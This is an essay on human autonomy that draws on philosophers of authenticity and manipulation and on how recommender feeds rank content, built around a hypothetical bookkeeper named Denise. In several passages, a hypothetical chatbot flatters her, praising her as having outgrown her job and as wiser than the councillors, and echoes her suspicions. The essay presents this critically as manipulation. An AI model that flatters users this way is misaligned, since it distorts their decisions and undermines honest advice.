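# Human autonomy under the influence of recommender systems and generative AI

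## What autonomy means

Personal autonomy, from the Greek for "self" and "rule", is the capacity to govern one's life by beliefs, values and choices that are one's own. Immanuel Kant built his moral philosophy on a version of the idea, and John Stuart Mill gave it a central place in liberalism. Autonomy matters in practice largely because it gives adults who can govern themselves a claim against people who would run their lives for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not "the product of manipulative or distorting external forces".

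Organizations that write principles for artificial intelligence (AI) give autonomy high priority but do not agree on what it means. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) compares their guidelines. The European Commission's expert group warned against coercion, deception and manipulation. Other organizations asked for control over automated systems or for the protection of human decision-making power, and some never defined autonomy. The term therefore covers problems that need different solutions. For example, a measure against fraudulent online manipulation does not help a passenger who cannot override a driverless car.

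The word "autonomy" covers many questions, as a hypothetical example shows. Denise is a bookkeeper at a haulage firm. At eight one evening she opens a video app, intending to watch for twenty minutes, but she doesn't put her phone down until a quarter past eleven. During the second hour, the app starts showing her clips of people who quit office jobs and are happier for it. Before bed she describes her own job to a chatbot and asks whether she should leave. The chatbot replies that she has clearly outgrown her job and offers to draft a resignation letter.

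Nobody forced Denise to do anything, but one might still ask whether she wanted to spend three hours on the app and, separately, whether she is glad that she wanted to. One might also ask where her wish to leave came from, whether she would still have it if she knew, and whether her new beliefs about life after office work are true. Even if the wish is hers and the beliefs are sound, she may be unable to act on them because the rent is due or the town has only one employer.

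### The software involved

The video app uses a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. It typically uses a record of what the user has done to predict how she will respond to each of many candidate items, then puts the most promising ones first.

The chatbot runs on a large language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines this as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as generating, translating or summarising language. Developers first train the model on a very large set of examples and then refine it, partly by rewarding the outputs that people prefer.

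Besides replying, an AI agent uses tools, takes actions on the web and pursues a goal with little or no human oversight. If Denise's chatbot had then sent the letter and applied for other jobs, it would have been working as an agent.

Engineers call a machine "autonomous" if it runs without anyone steering it, which invites confusion with human autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) point out in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that even a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense. It cannot consider whether clean floors are worth having. Some policy writers nevertheless fear that people must lose autonomy as machines gain it. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, argues that greater machine autonomy need not reduce human autonomy. In her example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and choose what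 he likes. Sarah keeps her autonomy because she delegated the task voluntarily and knew what she was doing.

If Sarah really had no time and nobody else to ask, she would depend on John. But everyone depends on other people and on electricity, so defining autonomy as independence would leave hardly anyone autonomous. Prunkl's test is whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. That seems right but incomplete, because we still need a way to tell which dependences meet that test.

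### Authenticity, agency and competence

Prunkl divides human autonomy into an internal side, authenticity, and an external side, agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own and not the product of manipulation or deception. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by some route other than the person's own reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices, and it requires meaningful options as well as an absence of barriers.

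A person can be entirely free to act and still lack authenticity. In a thought experiment from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), a dean wants a relaxed philosopher called Beth to work as hard as her colleague Ann, so he has brainwashers install Ann's values in Beth without her knowledge. Beth wakes up devoted to her work. She has the same options as before, nobody interferes with her choices, and she approves of her new zeal when she reflects on it, even though it comes from the dean's intervention.

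A person can lack agency even when she thinks clearly and her values are authentic. Prunkl mentions racially biased algorithms that keep people from getting health care. A patient may understand her illness and have excellent reasons for wanting a particular treatment, but still be unable to get it because a scoring program has put her below the cut-off.

Agency and authenticity also affect each other. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1985) discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he never wanted them. Philosophers call it adaptive preference formation when a person comes to want what is available. The fox's lack of options changes what he wants, so a failure of agency becomes a problem of authenticity. Prunkl thinks recommender systems can have the same effect by pre-selecting what people see. But no one could look through everything on a large platform without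 some filter, so if every narrowing of options made the resulting preferences inauthentic, nobody online would have an authentic preference.

Bengio and colleagues, with Prunkl as one of two lead writers, add competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation. A person needs competence both to judge whether she endorses her own reasons and to carry out a plan, so it supports authenticity and agency alike. Prunkl's earlier article, from 2023, listed the loss of competence to make decisions among the threats to agency, while philosophers usually pair competence with authenticity as the conditions of self-rule. Counting it under both fits Denise's case better, because at a quarter past eleven she is tired, which makes her worse at examining the chatbot's answer and at working out how many months' rent she has saved.

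### What makes a desire one's own

Everyone gets their values from influences such as parents, school, friends and advertising. An account of authenticity has to explain why a person's desires are still their own after some of these influences but not after others.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want another video. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate a further distinction in the essay with the example of a doctor who treats addicts. The doctor might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. He has a second-order desire but lacks what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition,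 which is wanting a particular desire to move him to act. Frankfurt thinks such volitions are essential to being a person. He calls creatures without them wantons, and includes animals, small children and some adults.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which of them prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his habit. He would crave the drug whatever he thought of it, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free, but holds that he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will". In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) described the underlying capacity as one of dividing one's consciousness, which lets people detach themselves from what is going on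 in their minds, observe it as if from a distance, and approve or disapprove of it.

Frankfurt would ask which of the addicts Denise resembled. If at ten o'clock she wanted another video but wished she would not act on that desire, she was watching against her own will. If she never considered whether she wanted to act on it, she was what Frankfurt calls a wanton, as most people are most weeks. If she likes being a person who watches videos all evening, Frankfurt would not object. Kant would have been stricter, because he thought that people who act on their inclinations without caring whether they ought to are ruled by something other than themselves.

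Gerald Dworkin's account is close to Frankfurt's but adds a condition. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and this identification meets certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his requirement that nothing influence the person "in ways which make the process of identification in some way alien" to her. By *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin had shifted the emphasis from identification to the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and accept them or try to change them. He would ask whether Denise could step back from her wish to resign and drop it if it looked foolish, and whether the chatbot's praise had influenced that reflection.

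Critics object that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If it means acknowledging that the desire is part of oneself, an addict can identify with his addiction without being autonomous. If it means approving of the desire, it excludes too much, because a man may dislike his own temper, but the temper is still his and other people may hold him responsible for it.

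The more serious problem is that second-order judgements also have causes. Beth approves of her zeal because the brainwashers installed the approval along with it. One could check her approval against a third-order desire, but they might have installed that too, and every further check would raise the same doubt. Dworkin's procedural condition is meant to stop this regress, but it can do so only if he can specify which influences count as alien. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, says that the burden on such a theory is to specify them. Vice argues that some people would meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous. Other philosophers abandon endorsement and equate autonomy with a set of competences, above all the ability to respond to reasons, although they tend to bring critical reflection back as one of the competences.

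John Christman's remedy is to examine how the desire came about. In his 1991 version, a desire is the person's own if she did not resist the process that gave it to her, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided that nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. His later book, *The Politics of Persons* (2009), makes alienation the test. As Prunkl summarises it, a desire is authentic if and only if the person would not feel alienated from it were she to reflect on it critically. This reflection must take in her history and be free of distorting factors.

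This deals with Beth fairly well, since she would presumably be appalled to learn what the dean did. The exception is brainwashing so thorough that it also left her indifferent to having been brainwashed. In that case, Christman has to fall back on the claim that something distorted her reflection, which is close to Dworkin's position.

Researchers can at least carry out part of the test, which is a large practical advantage. Prunkl infers that observing what users do cannot settle whether a system manipulates them. Someone has to give the users a chance to reflect and then find out whether they endorse what they did. In her article on delegation, she applies the same standard to social media, where recommender systems can manipulate people into staying longer than they would approve of on reflection. Denise might sit down the next morning with a list of the clips, an explanation of why the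 app chose each one, and the chatbot's reply. She would then consider whether she still wants to leave and whether she minds how she came to want it.

None of these three philosophers restricts what a person may autonomously want. On their accounts, Denise could choose a life of watching videos or a life of obedience. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, describes a deep division between accounts of this kind and those that require a person to be able to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to her choices. Reath notes that some of the stricter accounts treat holding values that clearly damage one's own fulfilment as a sign that one lacks autonomy. This is plausible to a degree, since a person who sincerely wants to be a slave does not seem to be a good example of self-rule. But it has a serious drawback, because whoever decides which values are acceptable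 can declare people she disapproves of non-autonomous and then overrule them for their own good.

### Options, independence and other people

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) treats autonomy as a feature of a whole life rather than of a single desire. An autonomous person is part author of her life, and for that she needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning that others do not coerce or manipulate her. Raz uses two examples to explain what counts as an adequate range. In one, a man is trapped for life in a pit, with enough food and no pain, and can decide only such things as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. In the other, a woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so everything she does is a matter of life and death. Raz thinks neither has an autonomous life, because the man has only trivial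 choices and the woman must always choose whatever keeps her alive.

The number of options therefore matters little. A feed with a million videos may be more like the pit than it seems if the videos are only different ways to spend the same evening. Raz would care more about whether Denise could get another job, retrain, or leave without losing her home. He would also object if someone had manipulated her into resigning, even if resigning turned out well.

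Relational theorists hold that people acquire the capacity for self-rule through others and can also lose it through them. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) brought together feminist philosophers who rejected the picture of the autonomous person as someone who stands alone but still thought autonomy was an ideal worth keeping. Some relational theorists treat good relationships as a cause of autonomy. Others, including Laitinen and Sahlgren, hold that respect from others and self-respect are part of autonomy itself. A woman who hears often enough that people like her cannot decide for themselves may come to believe it, and will then be less able to run her life even if nobody restricts her options. She would lack what Mackenzie, in a 2014 essay, called self-authorisation, which is regarding oneself as having the authority to govern one's own life.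 Mackenzie listed it alongside self-governance and self-determination, which correspond closely to authenticity and agency.

A stricter group within this tradition holds that autonomy requires substantive independence. They argue that a person who lives under another's command is not autonomous, even if she chose that arrangement freely and with a clear head. Their opponents reply that this requirement contains a hidden preference for certain ways of life, and a nun or a soldier who chose a life of obedience might well agree.

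Unlike the other philosophers, relational theorists would ask Denise whether she has friends or colleagues she could talk to about the job and, if so, why she asked a chatbot. They would also ask whether her manager values her judgement. If nobody at work consults her, a chatbot that lays out the considerations and leaves the decision to her may give her some confidence. But if she comes to need its approval before every decision, it could weaken her trust in herself.

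### Wellbeing, privacy and interference

Autonomy overlaps with several other things people want to protect from technology, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. Self-determination theory, a psychological theory that Laitinen and Sahlgren draw on, counts autonomy among the main constituents of wellbeing, so the two often increase or decrease together. But Denise might resign on advice she never examined and flourish, or she might think carefully for a month, decide to stay, and be miserable. In *Value of Autonomy*, Darwall draws on Joel Feinberg's thesis that the moral significance of rights lies in the possibility of claiming them, and writes of the authority to address claims and demands to other people. If autonomy is something Denise can demand of others, then someone who steers her for her own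 benefit has still overstepped, even if she ends up better off. An experiment showing that a feed makes people happier or sadder therefore does not show how it affects their autonomy.

Privacy concerns who knows what about a person and how much control she has over that information. A company that records every clip Denise watches but never uses the record has intruded on her privacy without affecting her choices. A misleading video sent to everyone can distort her choices without using any personal data. Privacy and autonomy are both at stake when a company uses what it knows about her to work out when or how she is easiest to influence.

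Autonomy also differs from the mere absence of interference. An addicted smoker may be helpless in this one part of her life even though no one interferes when she lights another cigarette. Interference can also leave autonomy intact. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow Charles Taylor's example of a red light, which interferes with a driver, though hardly anyone would say that it violates her autonomy, whereas a restriction on her religion would. How much an interference matters depends on what it stops a person from doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates freedom with the ability to act, and autonomy with the independence and authenticity of one's desires. This use of "autonomy" is narrower than Prunkl's, which includes much of this freedom under agency.

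The encyclopedia also distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. Denise's evening does not threaten her basic autonomy, and three hours of video would be no reason to take away her bank card. Any autonomy she has lost is limited, like the smoker's, to one part of her life. In her case that is one evening and perhaps one decision, although the decision is about her livelihood.

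## When influence undermines autonomy

Everyone's beliefs and tastes have outside causes, so the fact that an app and a chatbot helped to produce Denise's wish to resign doesn't show that anyone wronged her. Philosophers mostly treat the question of when influence wrongs someone as a question about manipulation. They distinguish manipulation from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative, and from rational persuasion, which offers her reasons to weigh, but they disagree about most of what lies in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, charm, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement, but no definition fits all ten well.

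A second example makes the rival definitions easier to compare. Denise's town is about to vote on a charge for lorries entering the centre. In one week she hears from four directions that the charge will put local haulage firms out of business:

- Her friend Omar, who drives for another firm, argues the point over lunch, using figures from a town that already has such a charge.
- Her video app puts a stranger's clip near the top of her feed, because clips that alarm her about work keep her watching.
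- Her chatbot, when she asks about the vote, replies that she has a better feel for business than the councillors and agrees with what she already suspects.
- A lorry-leasing company hires an actor to pose as a worried local shopkeeper, and pays the app to show the video to people who seem to fear for their jobs. Nothing marks it as an advertisement.

### Four tests

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that online manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily discover if she tried to work out what was affecting her decision. The manipulator typically finds and exploits a weakness in how she decides, such as an anxiety. If she sees through the attempt, it has failed and does not count as manipulation.

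Some manipulation, however, seems to happen openly. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and does her best to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision.

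Defenders of the hidden-influence test can reply that a person who sees the pressure either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and has simply acted on a bad reason. This reply is strained in Janice's case, since her father hardly forced her to stay at home. Klenk also has an objection that does not depend on intuitions about guilt trips. If manipulation must stay hidden, a car salesman who slyly appeals to a customer's pride manipulates her only if she fails to notice, and preventing the manipulation becomes partly her job. Klenk fears that governments would then educate the public and leave the manipulators alone.

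On Klenk's own test, one person acts manipulatively towards another if and only if (a) he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and (b) he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk first called this "careless influence" but later preferred "indifference", in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. The test is fairly easy to apply to software. For example, the meditation app Headspace sends its users reminders. If the designers would have sent them even if they gave users no insight into why they should meditate, because reminders increase use of the app, then the reminders are manipulative.

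However, a job candidate who wears a good suit to an interview may also meet both conditions. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling does too, as does much of what parents do with small children, and replies that manipulation is often harmless. That is consistent, but we then need a further theory to identify the influence that wrongs people. The test also misses some cases. Suppose Omar secretly asks three of Denise's colleagues to mention his figures to her, each as if by chance, because he sincerely wants her to see the reasons against the charge. Klenk would have to say that he isn't manipulating her, since he is not indifferent to her reasons, but Denise might still be annoyed to find out.

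Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reasoning. On a strict reading, the influence changes what a person does without involving her deliberation at all, as people imagine (probably wrongly) that subliminal advertising does. None of the encyclopedia's ten tactics would then count as manipulation, because Janice did deliberate. If bypassing reasoning only means that something non-rational enters the deliberation, too much counts as manipulation. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking would count, even though they are not obviously manipulative, and so would asking someone to imagine how she would feel in another person's place.

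Massimo Renzo's 2025 version is better. It holds that the manipulator uses the target's reasoning, intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons so that she falls short. But this test is hard to apply until someone specifies whether the reasons are moral or prudential, and whether they are reasons as she sees them or as they really are. Robert Noggle, also in 2025, proposed that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty belief or emotion, or giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. This covers lies, but it covers nagging only if giving in is always a mistake, and a parent who buys a child a phone to get some peace may have made a sensible decision.

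The remaining test applies Christman's idea of alienation. An influence undermines a person's autonomy if she would reject what it led her to want or believe once she learned how it worked and reflected on it clearly. This test is better for identifying attitudes that are not a person's own than for identifying people who have wronged her. A man who learns that he loves opera only because his father, whom he now despises, played it may feel estranged from his own taste, but his father did nothing wrong by playing it. And if the leasing company deceives Denise, it wrongs her even if she later doesn't mind because she would have voted the same way anyway.

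### One claim by four routes

The verdicts on Denise's four encounters differ more than one might expect.

| Route | Hidden? | Careless of her reasons? | Bypasses reasoning? | Would she reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's argument | No | No, if he chose it to show her reasons | No | Unlikely |
| Ranked feed | Partly: she knows the app ranks clips, but not why it chose this one | Yes as to watching, doubtful as to voting | Only on the loose reading | Depends on what she thinks of ranking by alarm |
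| Flattering chatbot | Partly: she sees the praise, but not why the model produces it | Yes, if its developers rewarded approval whatever the reasons | Only on the loose reading | Probably, if the praise did most of the work |
| Undisclosed advertisement | Yes | Yes | Only on the loose reading | Very probably |

Almost everyone would call the advertisement manipulative, but it does not bypass Denise's reasoning in the strict sense. She reasons sensibly from a shopkeeper's testimony and goes wrong only because the shopkeeper does not exist. This is a good reason to drop the strict version.

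The feed raises a problem for Klenk's condition (a). The company wants Denise to watch and doesn't care how she votes. By Klenk's conditions, the company manipulates her into watching, but any change in her politics is a side effect. Anyone who worries about how feeds affect elections therefore needs a test that covers side effects or a different complaint, such as recklessness.

If Omar leaves out the figures that hurt his case, or hints that their friends will think less of Denise for voting the other way, his influence becomes more like the advertiser's, even though he is a friend and uses arguments. Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book treats manipulation as a matter of degree for similar reasons. He thinks that cases resemble the clear examples more or less closely, and that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will be found. Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often better to identify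 the particular feature that bothers people and ask whether it is a problem. In Denise's feed, that feature would be the selection of alarming content, whether or not we call it manipulation.

### Nudges that adjust to the person

In 2008, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for any way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the cake. Defenders of nudges point out that some food has to go in front. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview is still not entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

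Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that personalised software makes nudging a different kind of power. Her example of a fixed nudge is a speed hump, which slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances. She contrasts this with Google Maps, where a driver may ignore a suggestion but then gets a new one based on her position and the live traffic. Yeung calls this a hypernudge and describes three feedback loops. The user's own behaviour changes what she sees next. Data about her goes back to the designer, who can store it and use it for something else. Trends across all users change what each of them sees.

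Scale also matters, because one change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time. Yeung cites a 2015 report that the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day but looked at only 300, so the ranking largely determined which posts people saw.

Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but her argument is conceptual and she does not measure their power. Google Maps is also a strange example of a sinister hypernudge, since the driver has chosen the destination and the constant adjustment helps her reach it. Personalisation and adjustment are therefore worrying only when the software serves a goal that the user does not share, because they make it much harder to resist. A driver can get used to a fixed speed hump, but if Denise starts skipping clips about redundancy, the ranking shifts towards whatever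 holds her attention instead, perhaps clips about rent. A hypernudge may be only a long series of ordinary nudges, but each one depends on how she responded to the last, whereas a cafeteria manager arranges the fruit the same way for every customer.

### When the system has changed the values too

Christman's test relies on Denise's own judgement, which the app may also have changed. Suppose that a year ago she wanted to care less about money. After months of clips about people who got rich, she is glad to be ambitious and thinks her old attitude was timid. Her first-order and second-order desires now agree, so she is autonomous by Frankfurt's account. But the agreement is little evidence of autonomy if the clips produced both desires, as the brainwashers did with Beth.

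In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) object to accounts that look only at how well a person's motives fit her present values, since she may have acquired those values in a suspect way. They propose that a change in a person is authentic only if she can, at least in principle, become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. They cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote about social media with the help of a slanted AI writing assistant. Only 10% of participants noticed the slant when it matched their own opinion, compared with 30% when it contradicted their opinion.

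The experiment shows that people can easily miss a bias, but it concerned a single opinion over a short period. Such shifts may accumulate into changed values, but Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they are postulating this. The condition is also rather weak, because people seldom notice themselves becoming more patient or more conservative with age, yet with a good enough diary they could in principle notice almost any change.

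Education often changes people in ways they would not have approved beforehand, so their earlier objections don't settle whether an influence undermined their autonomy. Asking whether Denise would have agreed last year to a year of these clips gives a plausible answer in her case. But the same test gives a bad answer for a woman who left the strict sect she grew up in after reading books that her younger self would have burned.

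Unlike Beth's brainwashers, a feed probably leaves most of a person's values unchanged. Denise still has old friends, memories and commitments that the app did not shape, and she can check her new ambition against them. Her endorsement of it deserves more weight if she still holds it after a few weeks away from the clips and some conversations with people who never saw them. If it fails this test, the damage may be hard to undo. Buijsman and colleagues point out that people can sometimes recover a lost competence simply by giving up the software, whereas a person whose values have changed faces internal resistance. Denise would have to argue herself out of something she now believes.

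### Wants that shrink to fit the options

Adaptive preferences are harder still to detect, because they require neither deception nor a manipulator. Suppose Denise used to enjoy long documentaries. Her app rarely offers them because fewer people finish them, and after a year she no longer misses them. She sincerely says she likes short clips. She has no second-order desire to like anything else, and she feels no alienation because she has never thought about what the app leaves out.

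There is some evidence that recommendations affect tastes as well as choices. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found in 2013 that an algorithm's recommendations influenced how highly people rated videos. Feminist philosophers raise a more serious worry when they observe that people living under oppressive norms often come to embrace them. Someone who seldom sees people like herself in a feed, or sees them only as stereotypes, might likewise come to believe she has fewer options and then report that she is content.

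Giving up a desire for something unavailable is often healthy. The fox in the fable unconsciously comes to see the grapes he cannot reach as sour. Elster distinguished this from character planning, in which a person deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. A footballer with a ruined knee who learns to love coaching has not lost his autonomy.

Asking why Denise's options narrowed, and whether she could have known, is more informative than giving her a month of documentaries and seeing what she chooses afterwards. If she went back to clips, her preference would look sturdier, but if she didn't, it would still be unclear whether she had recovered an old taste or acquired a new one. Denise doesn't know what the ranking left out, and the company benefits if she never asks, whereas the footballer knows what he has lost and nobody profits from his no longer wanting it. Her taste for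 clips may still be genuine, but she has a reason to re-examine it that he lacks.

### Influence that builds autonomy

Influence from other people can make a person more autonomous. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that authenticity involves understanding oneself as well as acting on one's second-order desires, and that people get much of this understanding from others. In one of his examples, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents does not realise that she would rather paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. In another, a mother asks her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. These questions may change what the lawyer and the son want, but they also leave both better able to run their own lives.

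Brown thinks that recommender systems can do something similar by prompting users to question who they are, but he says recommendations are most useful when people understand why they received them. Without an explanation, Denise might take a run of clips about quitting as a sign that the app has detected hidden unhappiness, when it may be showing them because they hold the attention of many bookkeepers, whether or not they are happy.

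Even manipulation can support autonomy. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would forgive him, but many would add that he should have used an honest method if he had one, which suggests that something was wrong with the manipulation even though it helped her. One explanation is that he briefly undermined her autonomy to protect it in the longer term. Philosophers who think manipulation is wrong only when it reduces autonomy overall can instead say that Irving did nothing wrong. The same disagreement would arise over an app that tricked people into logging off at the time they had chosen.

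### Disclosure and intention

Whether disclosure repairs the wrong depends on what the wrong was. If the leasing company labels its video as a paid advertisement with an actor, Denise no longer has a false belief about who is speaking. But the company still chose her because she fears for her job. Zaire fully understood the advertisements she was shown, and they still worked on her.

Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign explaining that the healthier food is more prominent so that customers will choose it. She thinks the sign may remove the deception but would probably make the nudge less effective. If the sign does weaken the nudge, the nudge worked partly because customers were unaware of it. If the nudge works as well as before, either customers are glad of the help or the sign does little to protect them, and we can't tell which from sales figures alone.

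Yeung then considers a news feed that favours certain political candidates. A notice that the algorithm promotes Facebook's commercial success would be far too vague to authorise this. A notice that it encourages users to favour Facebook's preferred candidates would be specific enough that those who stayed might count as having consented to the deception. But hardly anyone reads these notices. Yeung cites a 2008 estimate that reading the privacy policies one accepts would take 244 hours a year. When Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users for an experiment on emotions, it said they had all consented by accepting its terms of service. A notice is worth much more if it appears beside the item it describes and the user can turn the practice off without leaving the service.

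Whether manipulation requires intent matters here because software has no intentions in the ordinary sense, and the people who run it often intend something other than manipulation. Noggle's early account (1996) defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) criticises accounts of this kind, which define manipulation by what the influencer has in mind. *Interpersonal Manipulation* (Klenk) moves the emphasis from what manipulators intend to what they fail to do. This approach applies better to companies, since a company can neglect its users' reasons without anyone intending to manipulate them.

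Klenk also suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone reasons for action. This argument is much less convincing now that chatbots can set out reasons and answer objections. What developers reward largely determines whether a chatbot reveals reasons to Denise or merely pleases her.

We can resolve much of the dispute about intention by asking separately whether Denise's belief is her own and whether anyone is to blame for it. If a random fault in the ranking software had filled her feed with the same frightening clips, it would have affected her belief in the same way, but nobody would have manipulated her. Someone is to blame only if they intended the effect, or knew about it and let it continue. If a company's own tests show that its ranking increases people's fears about work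 and the company leaves the ranking unchanged, it has knowingly let the effect continue, even if none of its engineers wanted to frighten anyone.

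## How feeds infer what people want

Denise's video app estimates what she wants from her behaviour, because it can't ask her before every clip. In economics, a person's revealed preference is what she seems to want, judging by what she does, and her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. The two often agree, but when they differ, a feed built on revealed preference may keep showing people things they would rather not see, and the company may not notice.

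### From millions of clips to one screen

Platforms keep much of their ranking software secret, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, found a common design in company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation filters first remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or mark them to be ranked lower. A fast program that needs little computing power then selects about 500 candidates from what may be millions of remaining items. A larger model scores each candidate for this user at this moment, and the software sorts them by score. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the list as a whole, because five clips about the same scandal might each score well but be dull to watch together. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) also describes four stages and adds that the starting pool can contain billions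 of items.

X (formerly Twitter) released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Documentation that X (2026) issued with a May update describes a model adapted from xAI's language model Grok. For each post, the model predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, such as liking, replying, lingering, or blocking the author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to score the post. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. A further step lowers the scores of posts whose authors already appear in the list. The engineers say they removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant, so the model learns relevance from what users have done.

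Brown gives a simplified scoring formula, which he takes from Thorburn and his co-authors:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" means probability, and dwell time is how long the user looks at the item. The positive terms predict what the user will do, and the negative ones estimate what kind of item it is. Suppose the app is choosing between two clips about the lorry charge in Denise's town. One calmly explains the charge, and the other warns that her firm will be gone by Christmas. The scores below use invented predictions, with dwell time in minutes.

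| Term | Weight | Explainer: prediction | Explainer: points | Warning: prediction | Warning: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.9 | 3.60 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
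| Clickbait | −10 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| Total | | | 2.06 | | 2.70 |

The warning ranks first, although Denise is four times as likely to like the explainer. Her extra 24 seconds of watching add 1.6 points to the warning's score, more than the gap between the two clips. But if the clickbait filter had rated the warning 0.20 instead of 0.10, its score would have dropped to 1.70 and the explainer would have ranked first. As Thorburn and colleagues write, "No real platform optimizes solely for engagement", and the penalties can matter as much as the predictions.

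The weights are a business decision. Companies may choose them to maximise one overall measure, such as how many users stay with the service, and may revise them when the app changes. For example, a bigger "like" button attracts more likes, so each one means less. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports the weights that a former Facebook data scientist found in Twitter's 2023 code. A like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as 75. On those figures, a reply counted the same whether it was angry or grateful.

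### What a long session can mean

Brown describes a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos and want more of them, may think them a waste of time but have found this one eye-catching, may have watched it out of hatred, or may have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. The economist Amartya Sen argued more generally in the 1970s that nobody can infer a person's preferences from her choices without other information, such as what she says about them. Brown concludes that feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on signals that don't reveal those desires.

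Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. Refilling it would have been fine if the guest had been eating salad. Their mathematical model shows how a platform can make the host's mistake even if it cares only about its users' happiness.

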